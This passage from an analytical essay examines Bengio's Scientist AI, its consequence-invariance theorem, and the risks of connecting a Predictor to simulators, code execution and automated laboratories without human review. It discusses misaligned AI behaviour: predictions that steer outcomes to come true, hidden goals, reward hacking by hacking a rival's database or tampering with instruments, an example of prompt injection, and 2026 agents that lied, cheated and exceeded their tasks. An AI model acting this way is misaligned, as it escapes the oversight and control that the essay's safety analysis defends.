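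Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, disputed the claim about software in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He observed that most programs act without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix automatically, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. Programs that rely on human help exist mostly where people can still do something the software can't. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge every suggestion. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might be unable to verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

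The fuel-mix example is weak evidence about new experiments. Engineers test the range of adjustments before they sell the car, but a scientific AI is useful partly because it proposes things nobody has tested. On the other side of the argument, Yudkowsky reported little progress in stating precisely how much safety people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

Karnofsky later became more worried about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unconcerned about the risk, and wrote that he gave up that view after getting to know the field better. He changed his mind about the experts and the risk, which does not settle whether tools would be useful enough.

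Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who analysed oracle AI in 2012, reached a conclusion similar to Branwen's in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), without mentioning competition. Armstrong imagines a user who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, so for almost any goal a very effective plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the system often and always follow its advice.

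One commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That question is closer to the commercial argument than Armstrong's own argument is.

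A Predictor does not choose plans, so Armstrong's argument applies to it only indirectly. However, a manager could ask it how likely a laboratory is to make more discoveries if it stops approving each experiment individually, and an accurate answer might be 95%. The manager would then have a good argument for giving the system direct access, even though the system had no goal.

### Automated laboratories and the Genesis Mission

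Investors have put large sums into companies that combine AI with automated laboratories. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched Periodic Labs in September 2025 with $300 million. The company aims to build AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to operate, partly to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Lila Sciences promises "scientific superintelligence" and is building what it calls AI Science Factories. By October 2025 it had raised $550 million, and investors valued it at more than $1.3 billion.

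These plans make waiting for human approval expensive. If a company spends $100 million a year on a laboratory, two idle days cost about $550,000. A well-run laboratory would work on other approved experiments in the meantime, so the cost could be much lower. But a company that promises investors a continuous stream of experimental data has little reason to advertise a human approval step.

The phrase "autonomous laboratory" doesn't specify who approves what. OpenAI's trial at Ginkgo did not require a scientist to approve each mixture, while researchers still reviewed sequences and protocols in Google's prototype. Both companies face intense competition, so competition alone does not determine which arrangement a company chooses.

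Governments also compete with one another. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme unrelated to the bioreactor system of the same name. The order describes a race for global dominance in AI. It directs the department to build a platform that connects the national laboratories' computers and scientific data to AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. By the end of 2025, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Google and Periodic Labs.

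The order also gave the department 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review its capacity for robotic laboratories that can run AI-directed experiments. It sets requirements for cybersecurity, user vetting and ownership of results, but it doesn't specify when a person must approve an experiment. The laboratories' existing safety rules still apply, so this omission doesn't permit them to skip approval. Still, the programme has a public target for productivity and no comparable target for review.

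### Competition or ordinary automation

Better evidence that competition removes reviewers would be a case where an organisation stopped having a person approve the outputs because a rival was faster. Advanced chess and high-frequency trading come close, but neither is a science.

The best-documented laboratories do not fit this description. Adam, the yeast robot, belonged to a university group and A-Lab to a publicly funded laboratory, and neither needed approval for each experiment. Their builders wanted to find out whether a machine could choose experiments, and there was no existing reviewer for competition to remove. These cases show that automation spread, but it would probably have spread without commercial pressure.

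Branwen's example of American military drones is harder to classify because the immediate problem was a shortage of reviewers, but military rivalry also contributed. Branwen describes an air force that struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and signs that operational pressure was leading these overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. Branwen also presents autonomous drones as a way for the United States to stay ahead of Russia and China.

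The remedy depends on why laboratories leave out human approval. If they find it inconvenient, a university or funder could require it without much loss to anyone. But if they leave it out because their competitors do, a laboratory that restores it alone will fall behind, so a rule would have to cover the whole field. Companies seldom publish their approval procedures, so outsiders might not notice if one removed a reviewer to keep up with competitors.

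### Priority, grants and patients

Scientists compete even when they have nothing to sell. The first team to publish a discovery usually gets most of the credit, which helps it win grants and jobs. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these races in structural biology and found that teams beaten to publication received about 20% fewer citations. That is a real loss, but much smaller than in the patent example, where the loser gets nothing.

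Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* is more relevant to review. They found that researchers finished the most promising structures faster but measured them less well, apparently because those structures attracted more competition. The pattern was weaker among scientists at centres that cared less about publishing first. This is good evidence that competition can make scientists spend less time on quality, but it concerns scientists who cut short their own work rather than dismissing an outside reviewer.

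Grants also impose deadlines. A three-year grant-funded project that needs 50 two-day approvals, one after another, would lose about 9% of its time to them. A scientist who has to show results before applying for renewal might reasonably ask to approve a whole series of experiments at once.

Patients have a stronger claim than investors or scientists, because some will die while they wait. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency later created faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases, which it can approve on early signs that they are likely to help. It kept its reviewers but changed the evidence it required. A hospital using a Scientist AI could respond to similar pressure by reviewing urgent outputs first.

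### What keeps reviewers in place

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect a very different future from Branwen's. They think that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. On this view, easier prediction would create more work for reviewers. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that well-understood market and regulatory measures can deal with safety.

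The essay's argument about markets depends on whether anyone can trace the harm. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars, unlike in social media, because it is clear who caused an accident and who is liable. By this standard, an explosion in an automated laboratory would give its owner a strong reason to keep reviewers, but a false prediction that misleads other laboratories for years would not, because few people could trace their losses to it.

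Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $1 billion that contributed to a $1 trillion catastrophe could pay at most 0.1% of the cost. The threat of a lawsuit therefore protects people better against moderate, traceable accidents than against the disasters that most concern Bengio and colleagues.

Insurers can make the risk expensive before anything goes wrong. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurance companies have balked at covering losses related to AI. A company without cover bears more of any loss itself, which gives it more reason to use human review. An insurer could also offer cover on condition that a qualified person approves certain experiments. But if the insurer accepted automatic checks instead, the company might lose a reason to employ reviewers.

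Andrew Forde, who heads AI research at the consulting firm KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust a bridge because they trust the system behind it. Engineers sign off the drawings, inspectors check the work, and an engineer who gets the numbers wrong can lose the right to practise. Forde sees nothing comparable for AI yet. A similar system for AI would require a person to sign off even if that person rarely found an error, because somebody has to answer for the result. This requirement is also the system's weakness as a safety measure, since it could leave a reviewer with all of the responsibility and too little time to check.

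Biology already has rules that require human approval. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health research money must get a biosafety committee's approval before starting many kinds of genetic-engineering experiment. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must apply to the FDA and normally wait 30 days before starting. The FDA rule applies to all competitors, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage. The biosafety requirement, however, may not apply to a privately funded laboratory. Committees usually approve a project rather than each experiment, so a closed loop could run thousands of experiments under one approval if they all stayed within its terms.

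Journals and conferences apply pressure after an experiment is done. STOC's new rules make authors defend their papers publicly, and the dispute over A-Lab's materials showed how quickly other scientists can challenge a prominent result. This gives a laboratory that cares about its reputation a reason to check its claims before publication. But because the experiment has already taken place, such checks protect the scientific record more than the people near the experiment.

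Companies can also make money from safety. Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will grow by nearly 500%, to US$21 billion a year by 2035. Patriquin also cites a RAND report from March suggesting that spending on trust could pay for itself by encouraging more people to use AI. But much of this money may go to software, and software that reassures customers could replace reviewers as easily as help them.

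### LawZero's public money and its users

LawZero has no shareholders, and it describes its nonprofit structure as a way to insulate itself from market and government pressures that could compromise safety. Bengio doubts that commercial laboratories such as OpenAI will stay true to their original missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

LawZero is a nonprofit, but it still has to pay for computers and staff. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* puts its initial donations at a reported US$30 million, or about C$40 million. The Gates Foundation gave it a grant in August 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. NVIDIA has also invested in Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, so it has a financial interest in laboratories that run with little human help. This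 does not show that NVIDIA influences LawZero's research.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, about seven times its initial donations. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies. The public money reduces LawZero's need to sell a product quickly, but it also makes LawZero more dependent on governments, even though its structure was supposed to protect it from government pressure.

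Canada and Germany want economic results from AI as well as safety. When they agreed on a digital alliance in December 2025, their ministers stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*. The alliance was to begin with a declaration encouraging the commercialisation and adoption of AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls for wide adoption and global competitiveness built on trust and safety. Announcing the LawZero funding, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described Scientist AI as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". None of these statements includes a request that LawZero weaken human review, but a government that pays for national competitiveness may lose patience with a system that produces answers faster than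 anyone can use them.

LawZero's growth plans could add to its need for money. Sam Ramadori, its co-president, told Patriquin that the staff could grow from about 40 to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300. Ramadori also said the team would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is a sensible attitude for a safety organisation, but it may be harder to maintain if LawZero has to pay more than 300 people.

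The funding protects the people who build the Predictor more than those who will use it. A drug company using a Scientist AI would still be racing its competitors, and removing its own reviewers would still save time. LawZero could make human review a condition of use, but it would have to inspect customers to enforce this, and those who objected could choose a less restrictive system. In his early essay proposing AI scientists, Bengio acknowledged that a safe design would not stop others from building unsafe systems to gain market share or a military advantage. He called this a political and legal problem that would need national and international regulation.

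LawZero's first product could make human reviewers easier to remove. The nonprofit's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models, and Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, mentioned the Canadian AI company Cohere to Patriquin as a possible partner. The guardrail would screen the actions of AI agents automatically, much faster than people could. This would be a clear improvement for a company that had no check at all, but a company with human reviewers could replace them with the guardrail. LawZero's nonprofit status would not affect that decision.

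## What each kind of access does to the safety argument

If a company replaces its reviewers with an automatic guardrail, it relies more heavily on the rest of the safety argument. For a Scientist AI, the most precise version of that argument is the theorem that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026. The theorem covers the trained Predictor but not the machines connected to it. Connecting a simulator, a computer or a laboratory doesn't change the Predictor, but each connection makes some of the theorem's assumptions harder to defend.

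### What training must never reward

One way to make accurate predictions is to change the world to fit them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If training rewarded accuracy about events that the Predictor's own answers could influence, it might favour Predictors whose answers help make their predictions come true.

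Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive. It requires that the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep do not favour a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its released answers.

The Predictor can still forecast consequences, which the Guardrail needs in order to work. Training may penalise it for wrongly forecasting an explosion, but not for giving an answer that led to one. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the intended result to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. He rules out two-way interaction with the world during training. He also rules out training the Predictor to reduce anticipated future errors, since it could do so by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

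The 2026 paper also has a formal version of the requirement, based on relabelling future events. A permitted relabelling leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, like swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training meets the requirement if no permitted relabelling changes how it treats a Predictor.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released prediction influences the direction. A Predictor that steered the number towards 10 from both sides would treat 10 differently from −10, which breaks the symmetry between up and down. A Predictor that steered towards zero would not break it, because swapping up and down leaves zero where it is. The protection therefore covers only steering that breaks an available symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many symmetries exist for real harms.

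### The bound and its exclusions

Training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The result is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

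If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, because a limit that holds within every band also holds for the average over all of them, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments about each of them. If each wrong judgment had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure only gives a sense of scale. The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariance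 leaves no training signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

The theorem doesn't cover agentic Scaffolds (code that uses the Predictor to pursue a goal), honest mistakes, hostile queries, or groups of interacting Predictors. An automated laboratory could easily involve all four. Its Scaffold might pursue a research goal, with one Predictor assessing experiments and another screening them, while both read documents from the internet.

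### Why the bound depends on the connection

In the theorem, "dangerous" describes the effects of a Predictor's filtered answers, which depend on who or what receives them. The same network could be safe when a chemist reads its answers and dangerous when a robot acts on them. R_shell can therefore change with the recipient even if the network's design stays the same, so an operator who adds a connection can't assume the old estimate still applies.

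Suppose causing a certain disaster takes 100 wrong safety judgments while chemists check every experiment, but only five once robots act directly. If each wrong judgment has a 1% chance of occurring, as in the chatbot example, the share of dangerous Predictors would rise from 10⁻²ⰰ to 10⁻¹⁰. If training then made them a million times as common, their share would still be negligible with the chemists but could reach one in 10,000 without them. If a single wrong judgment were enough, the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare would no longer apply, because it covers only harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance.

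Direct connections can also use up a risk budget much faster. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among individual releases, provided that somebody can show how the separate risks combine. If they add, a budget of 5 on the log-odds scale covers 500 releases of 0.01 each. A team that reviews 20 outputs a day would reach that number in 25 days, while a program that started ten actions a second would reach it in 50 seconds.

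| Connection | What goes out | What comes back | What an operator can undo | Assumption under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Input values for a model | A calculated result | Almost everything, until somebody acts on the result | The data labels separate facts from claims |
| Code execution | A program | Program output, files and text from other computers | Changes to files with backups, but not sent messages or leaked data | People have audited the code that acts |
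| Laboratory | Instructions for robots | Measurements of real substances | Very little | Harm takes many errors, and withholding an answer is safe |

### Simulators

The main risk with a simulator is a false result that looks excellent. A search for the highest score favours candidates that the simulator overrates, even if nothing in the system is trying to exploit its errors. If the simulator's errors vary as much as the candidates' true quality, and both follow a bell curve, half of the winner's lead in score over a typical candidate is error, on average. The winner's error grows with the size of the search, averaging about 1.8 standard deviations for the best of 100 candidates and 2.7 for the best of 10,000.

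A well-trained Predictor could correct for this if the Scaffold labelled the results properly. The 2026 design treats an executed program's output as a fact, but the fact is only that the program returned that number. The Predictor can learn from records of such outputs that this simulator's best scores are usually exaggerated. If the Scaffold instead recorded that the drug binds strongly to its target, the Predictor would treat the exaggeration as a measurement. A Scaffold that adds results automatically could make this mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

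An AI can do almost nothing with a simulator that accepts only numbers within fixed limits except run simulations. Access to a simulator that accepts scripts or arbitrary files is closer to code execution and carries the same risks. Even a numerical simulator can produce dangerous information, for example when a search using a toxicity model generates a list of poisons. Deleting the list contains that information only if nobody has copied it.

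Bengio and colleagues allow tools such as simulators, databases and code under certain conditions. Using the tool must reduce the error in the answer to the current question, and the Predictor may use the result only as information for that answer. The Predictor must not learn to use tools to steer the world. One simulation that helps answer a chemist's question easily fits these conditions. A search that runs for weeks to make a discovery is harder to describe as work on the current question.

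### Code execution

Because the Predictor returns only probabilities, another component has to write the program. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator that proposes ideas and doesn't have to meet the Predictor's standard of neutrality, because the Predictor evaluates its proposals. An operator could also use the Predictor to screen programs written by an ordinary AI agent. In both arrangements, safety depends heavily on the screening.

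Programs are difficult to screen because their behaviour can depend on inputs they haven't received yet. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a particular action. A program written to analyse data might delete the wrong folder, use a stored password to enter another machine or start more programs. If ten programs ran every second and a person first checked after an hour, 36,000 would already have run. The operator could restore files from a backup, but could not recall a message or recover leaked data.

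Code execution also weakens the claim that people have audited the part of the system that acts. They can read the Scaffold before installing it, but they can't read the programs that the system will write later. If one of those programs includes its own loop and its own rule for choosing the next step, it becomes an unaudited addition to the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues require every choice made outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, so an operator would have to audit these programs as well or prevent them from making such choices.

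Programs can also return text that contains instructions, such as a web page telling the reader to ignore all earlier rules. Contextualization would record only that somebody wrote those words, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to be somewhat resistant to this kind of attack. An ordinary language model that writes the programs would lack this protection.

### Laboratories

In a laboratory, an honest mistake can injure someone. A reaction that stays cool in a one-millilitre tube may overheat in a one-litre flask of the same shape. The flask has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface area, so each square centimetre must carry away ten times as much heat. A Predictor with little data on the reaction could underestimate the danger, and a Guardrail that relied on its estimate would let the experiment start. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the harm comes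 from a single mistake caused by too little data.

A program that checks instructions might not catch the mistake either. In Ginkgo's laboratory, a unit-conversion error got past the automatic check and ruined a plate. With reactive chemicals, a similar error could cause a fire or release a toxic gas while the building was empty. People could replace the equipment, but they couldn't undo an injury or retrieve an escaped organism.

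The assumption that withholding an answer is safe is also harder to defend in a laboratory. It usually holds before a reaction starts. Once the flask is heating up, however, a Scaffold might request a prediction about whether to add coolant, and a reply of "no prediction" would leave the temperature rising. The safe default changes during the experiment, from not starting, to cooling, to releasing pressure. An engineer would normally add a physical cut-off that works whatever the software does.

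A large advantage of real measurements over simulated ones is that they can expose an error shared by the Predictor and the simulator. They still need careful labels, because a furnace temperature is a measurement, but the claim that a robot made the intended compound is an interpretation. A-Lab's critics disputed that kind of claim.

### When results go into the next question

An experiment's result can return to the system as part of the next question or as training data. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues design the Predictor to keep no memory of earlier questions. They warn that feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question would turn it into an agent. The text of the question would then serve as its memory. By the fiftieth experiment, the question might contain the previous 49 results, the reason for each experiment and the goal of the project.

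They also worry that a hidden agent inside the network could work out its situation from the wording of a question. One safeguard is to leave out any mention of the AI, and another is to tell it to assume that its answers have no effect on the world. Both are awkward in a closed loop, because a log of experiments that the system chose is largely a record of its own influence. Assuming that its answers never have any effect would contradict the log. The same paper warns that if an assumption is impossible, the correct probability is undefined and any answer could satisfy the training objective. Assuming only that somebody will delete the current answer avoids the contradiction, but the estimate then ignores the experiment that the answer is about to start.

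Direct access also makes self-fulfilling predictions more likely. Suppose the Scaffold requests the probability that a reactor will exceed 200 degrees tomorrow, and turns on the heater if the answer is above 50%. Answers of 2% and 98% could both be correct. The 2026 design allows the Scaffold to choose between such answers using audited rules, such as taking the one with the lower predicted risk. If a chemist instead decided whether to turn on the heater, based on other considerations, the answer would affect the result much less.

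Choosing experiments by their information gain could also reward hacking. Breaking into a rival laboratory's database could score very highly, since the answer might already be there. Altering an instrument so that it always gave clear readings could raise the estimated gain without teaching anyone anything. Bengio and colleagues write that experiment design must guard against this kind of tampering with the sources of information gain. They propose excluding hacking from the allowed experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans experiments.

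A human reviewer would reject a plan to read a rival's files without needing a specific rule against it. In an automatic loop, the designers must have ruled out such a plan in advance. This would be fairly easy for a robot with a fixed set of samples and instruments, but much harder for a system that can write any program.

### Retraining on experiments the system chose

The 2026 paper does not allow the results of the Predictor's released answers to affect the training run that produced the Predictor. Researchers may add those results to a larger dataset as ordinary records and use them in a later run. Read literally, this rule would let a laboratory retrain every night on the day's experiments, as long as each run rewarded only agreement with the evidence.

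There is a good argument that this is legitimate. If a theory predicts that a drug works at a certain dose and a test shows that it doesn't, the result counts against the theory no matter who chose the dose. In Bayesian statistics, the choice of experiments does not bias the conclusion if that choice depends only on recorded information and every result enters the dataset. The new Predictor also gets no reward for discoveries that the old one led to.

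However, the theorem assumes that training starts from a distribution of untrained networks in which dangerous ones are rare. Fornasiere and colleagues start from random settings because a random network has no coherent goals. Retraining a large network from scratch every night would be very expensive, so an operator would probably continue from the previous night's version. If that version was dangerous, R_shell would be 1 for the new run and the bound would offer no protection.

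Even if every run started from scratch, the risks would add up. If each run had at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, a year of nightly runs could have up to about a 1-in-2,700 chance of producing at least one.

Operators could also break the rule by choosing the most successful version. If a company runs ten laboratories and copies the Predictor from the one with the most discoveries, it has selected a Predictor for its consequences. Keeping the version with the fewest errors on new experiments would have the same flaw, because a Predictor could score well by steering the laboratory towards experiments whose results are easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues forbid selection by errors measured after release, and allow only measures calculated from the run's fixed dataset. This rule is demanding for scientists, who would naturally want to keep whichever version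 had predicted new results best.

The formal symmetry applies to only one run at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem. Once results enter the new dataset, the old Predictor's answers and their effects are part of the past, which the relabellings don't change. Every run could pass the test while the series drifted in one direction. A bias that grew by 1% with each nightly run would be about 38 times as strong after a year, while one that shrank by 1% each night would fall to less than 3% of its original strength. Biases seem more likely to weaken on claims that the laboratory keeps testing, and to strengthen on claims that it never tests.

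The theorem also requires a neutral dataset, one that nobody has selected to bring about a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such selection is very unlikely to happen by accident, and they don't analyze deliberate attacks. Their position is reasonable when the data come from many scientists with different aims, but harder to defend when an earlier version of the same system chose most of the experiments, especially if that version had hidden goals and could use the experiments to shape its successor.

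Data chosen by people are not fully independent either, because when scientists follow the Predictor's advice, its answers shape the next dataset. But scientists also draw on outside knowledge and doubts, and they run some experiments that the system would have ranked low. They also work slowly enough that the system may be retrained once a year instead of 365 times. A scientist who approves every suggestion without thinking adds almost none of this, and the data would look much like a closed loop's.

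Occasionally retraining a model from scratch, on complete records that include many independently chosen experiments, seems to meet both the wording and the purpose of consequence-invariance. Updating the same network every night, using only experiments that it chose, probably doesn't, because the 2026 paper rules out a feedback loop in which a model's released outputs generate its own training updates. Calling each night's update a new run would make little practical difference.

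### Whether a goal-free Predictor makes a safe system

Supporters of direct access can fairly say that any goals a Predictor may have come from training, not from a robot connected to it later. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers build as a visible loop around a model, from implicit agency, which arises inside the network without anyone designing it. LawZero is mainly concerned with agency that is dangerous or out of control. The goal of a closed loop built around a Predictor would be written in code that people could read and change.

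Bengio and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that a useful AI must run experiments. They argue that people or audited code can take the actions while the Predictor remains consequence-invariant. If that works, the component that estimates the danger of each action would have no incentive to affect whether the action goes ahead. Most current AI agents have no comparable component.

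During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond the tasks people had given them, sometimes in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that this happened because the agents learned to imitate text by people who had goals, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for achieving results. The Predictor's training is designed to avoid both causes, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a Predictor would behave. They are also not evidence that the alternative works, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI.

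Part of Bengio's explanation still applies to a closed loop. He argues that staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a system that searches well for ways to reach its goal will tend to find them. Both the goal and the search can come from a scaffold rather than the neural network.

The central objection to treating a goal-free Predictor as proof of a safe system is that the Scaffold around it can give the system a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves note that scaffolding can easily make a predictive language model goal-directed. They also write that users have no channel for giving a Scientist AI a drive to resolve uncertainty. That may be true of the Predictor, but a Scaffold that keeps ordering experiments until the uncertainty falls below 5% gives the whole system such a drive.

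Auditing helps less than it first seems to, because people can read the goal in the code without knowing which actions it will lead to. Suppose a Scaffold ranks 1,000 plans for finding a new superconductor by their predicted chance of success. The top plan might take computing time from other projects because the extra time improves its chances. The Predictor's answers would all have been honest, and an auditor would have found only a short instruction to choose the best plan. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans of action could bring back the risks of such intermediate goals, even without a reward.

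The Guardrail might block that plan, but a search over many plans can also find dangerous ones that the Guardrail wrongly allows. If the Guardrail missed 1% of dangerous plans and the Scaffold tried 100 versions of one, there would be a 63% chance of at least one getting through, assuming independent misses. The Predictor would not stop the plan for moral reasons either. LawZero says the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. Any restraint has to come from rules people have built into the system.

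The objection is stronger than the defence when the loop can run arbitrary code or control a laboratory. The defence relies on a theorem about the Predictor, and the theorem explicitly excludes the agent that such a loop creates. Defenders would need a separate safety argument for the Scaffold, which Bengio and colleagues list as future work. The defence is much stronger for a simulator that accepts only numbers, because the Scaffold can do little with it except calculate.

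### How access can weaken both protections at once

Direct access weakens the argument that the Predictor has no goals, because fewer errors are needed to cause harm and the loop adds memory and a goal. It also removes human review, which is the backup if that argument is wrong. In the earlier example, where the two protections each fail 10% of the time, removing review raises the chance that no protection works from 1% to 10%. If access also doubled the no-goals argument's chance of failing, the figure would be 20%.

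Having people check the results afterwards would restore only part of the protection. They would be judging the system's conclusions from experiments the system had selected, perhaps using a Predictor trained on the same experiments. If the system had hidden goals, it could avoid the tests most likely to reveal them. Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing if they ordered some experiments of their own, but they would need enough laboratory time to run them.

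The two protections don't always weaken together. A company that connects a Predictor to a numerical simulator can stop approving each run and still have a person check the results before anyone uses them. It can't do the same with a laboratory, because the experiment is itself one of the actions the reviewer was supposed to check.

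## Ways to get more checking from the same reviewers

Several arrangements between human approval of every experiment and no human approval let the same reviewers cover more work, but each leaves some of the judging to software or to nobody. The risk depends on which mistakes could occur in the work that people no longer judge and whether anyone could repair the damage.

### Sorting by predicted harm

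In the 2025 design for Scientist AI, the Guardrail refers only ambiguous or high-risk queries to people. In an earlier example, it flagged 585 of 10,000 outputs, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. A team that checks 20 outputs a day could read the flagged ones in about 29 days, instead of 500 days for all 10,000. If the reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous outputs they read, they stop 81 of the 100. Reading everything with the same care would stop 90, so sorting cuts the reading by 94% but lets nine more dangerous outputs through.

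The operator can change the threshold for flagging outputs. Suppose a more cautious setting flagged 98 of the dangerous outputs and 20% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would stop about seven more dangerous outputs but would read about 1,500 more outputs in total. At $500 a review, each additional catch would cost roughly $100,000. That is cheap if a dangerous output does $10 million of harm, but the longer queue would have other drawbacks.

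The Swedish mammography trial described earlier used a mild form of sorting. An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each image, so a person still saw every image.

In a Utah pilot that could eventually remove doctors from most cases, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Doctors were still reviewing these recommendations and agreed with 91% of them. For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would question about 65 of those. If doctors had reviewed only the cases the AI did not approve, they would not have seen those 65.

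Many of the renewals that doctors questioned were probably fine. The doctors had asked for more information, but a second doctor found about two thirds of these renewals appropriate without it, leaving about 22 per 1,000 requests still in question. Doctors also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would save doctors' time, but the AI would also approve some requests that a doctor would have stopped, unless it got better at telling the cases apart. The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

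Sorting is least reliable when the Predictor scores the risk of its own outputs, because one error can produce both a bad answer and a low risk score. Suppose the Predictor wrongly treats an ingredient as stable at 90 degrees. It will rate a reaction at that temperature as likely to succeed and unlikely to explode, so the Guardrail will not refer it to anyone. If 10 in every 1,000 answers contained a dangerous mistake of this kind, a separate risk model that missed 10% of them would let through 1. A risk score based on the same error could let through all 10.

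More computing power would not solve this. It brings the Predictor closer to the ideal posterior, but Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to that posterior, not the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that the ingredient decomposes, even the ideal posterior will assign a low probability to an explosion. Their theorem does not establish that the data reveal the relevant hazards.

An operator can make the errors less similar by taking part of the risk score from a source other than the Predictor. For example, chemists know many chemical groups that tend to make a compound explosive, and a simple program can search for them.

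The 2026 design also includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements such as "this ingredient is stable at 90 degrees". The system can release these statements with its answer, and a chemist may spot an error much faster by reading them than by reconstructing the reasoning. However, the Predictor also judges how probable the statements are, and under this arrangement the chemist reads them only if the Guardrail flags the answer.

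### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can do nearly all the work of checking an argument. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every logical step.

In October 2026, Axiom Math used the proof assistant Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

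The work also exposed errors that human readers had missed before publication. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They avoided the problem by taking a different route.

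A Lean proof leaves people less to read because they need to check only what the theorem states, not how the proof works. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions behind Axiom's statement. At 100 lines an hour, one person would take 56 hours to read those lines and more than 200 working years to read all 43.1 million.

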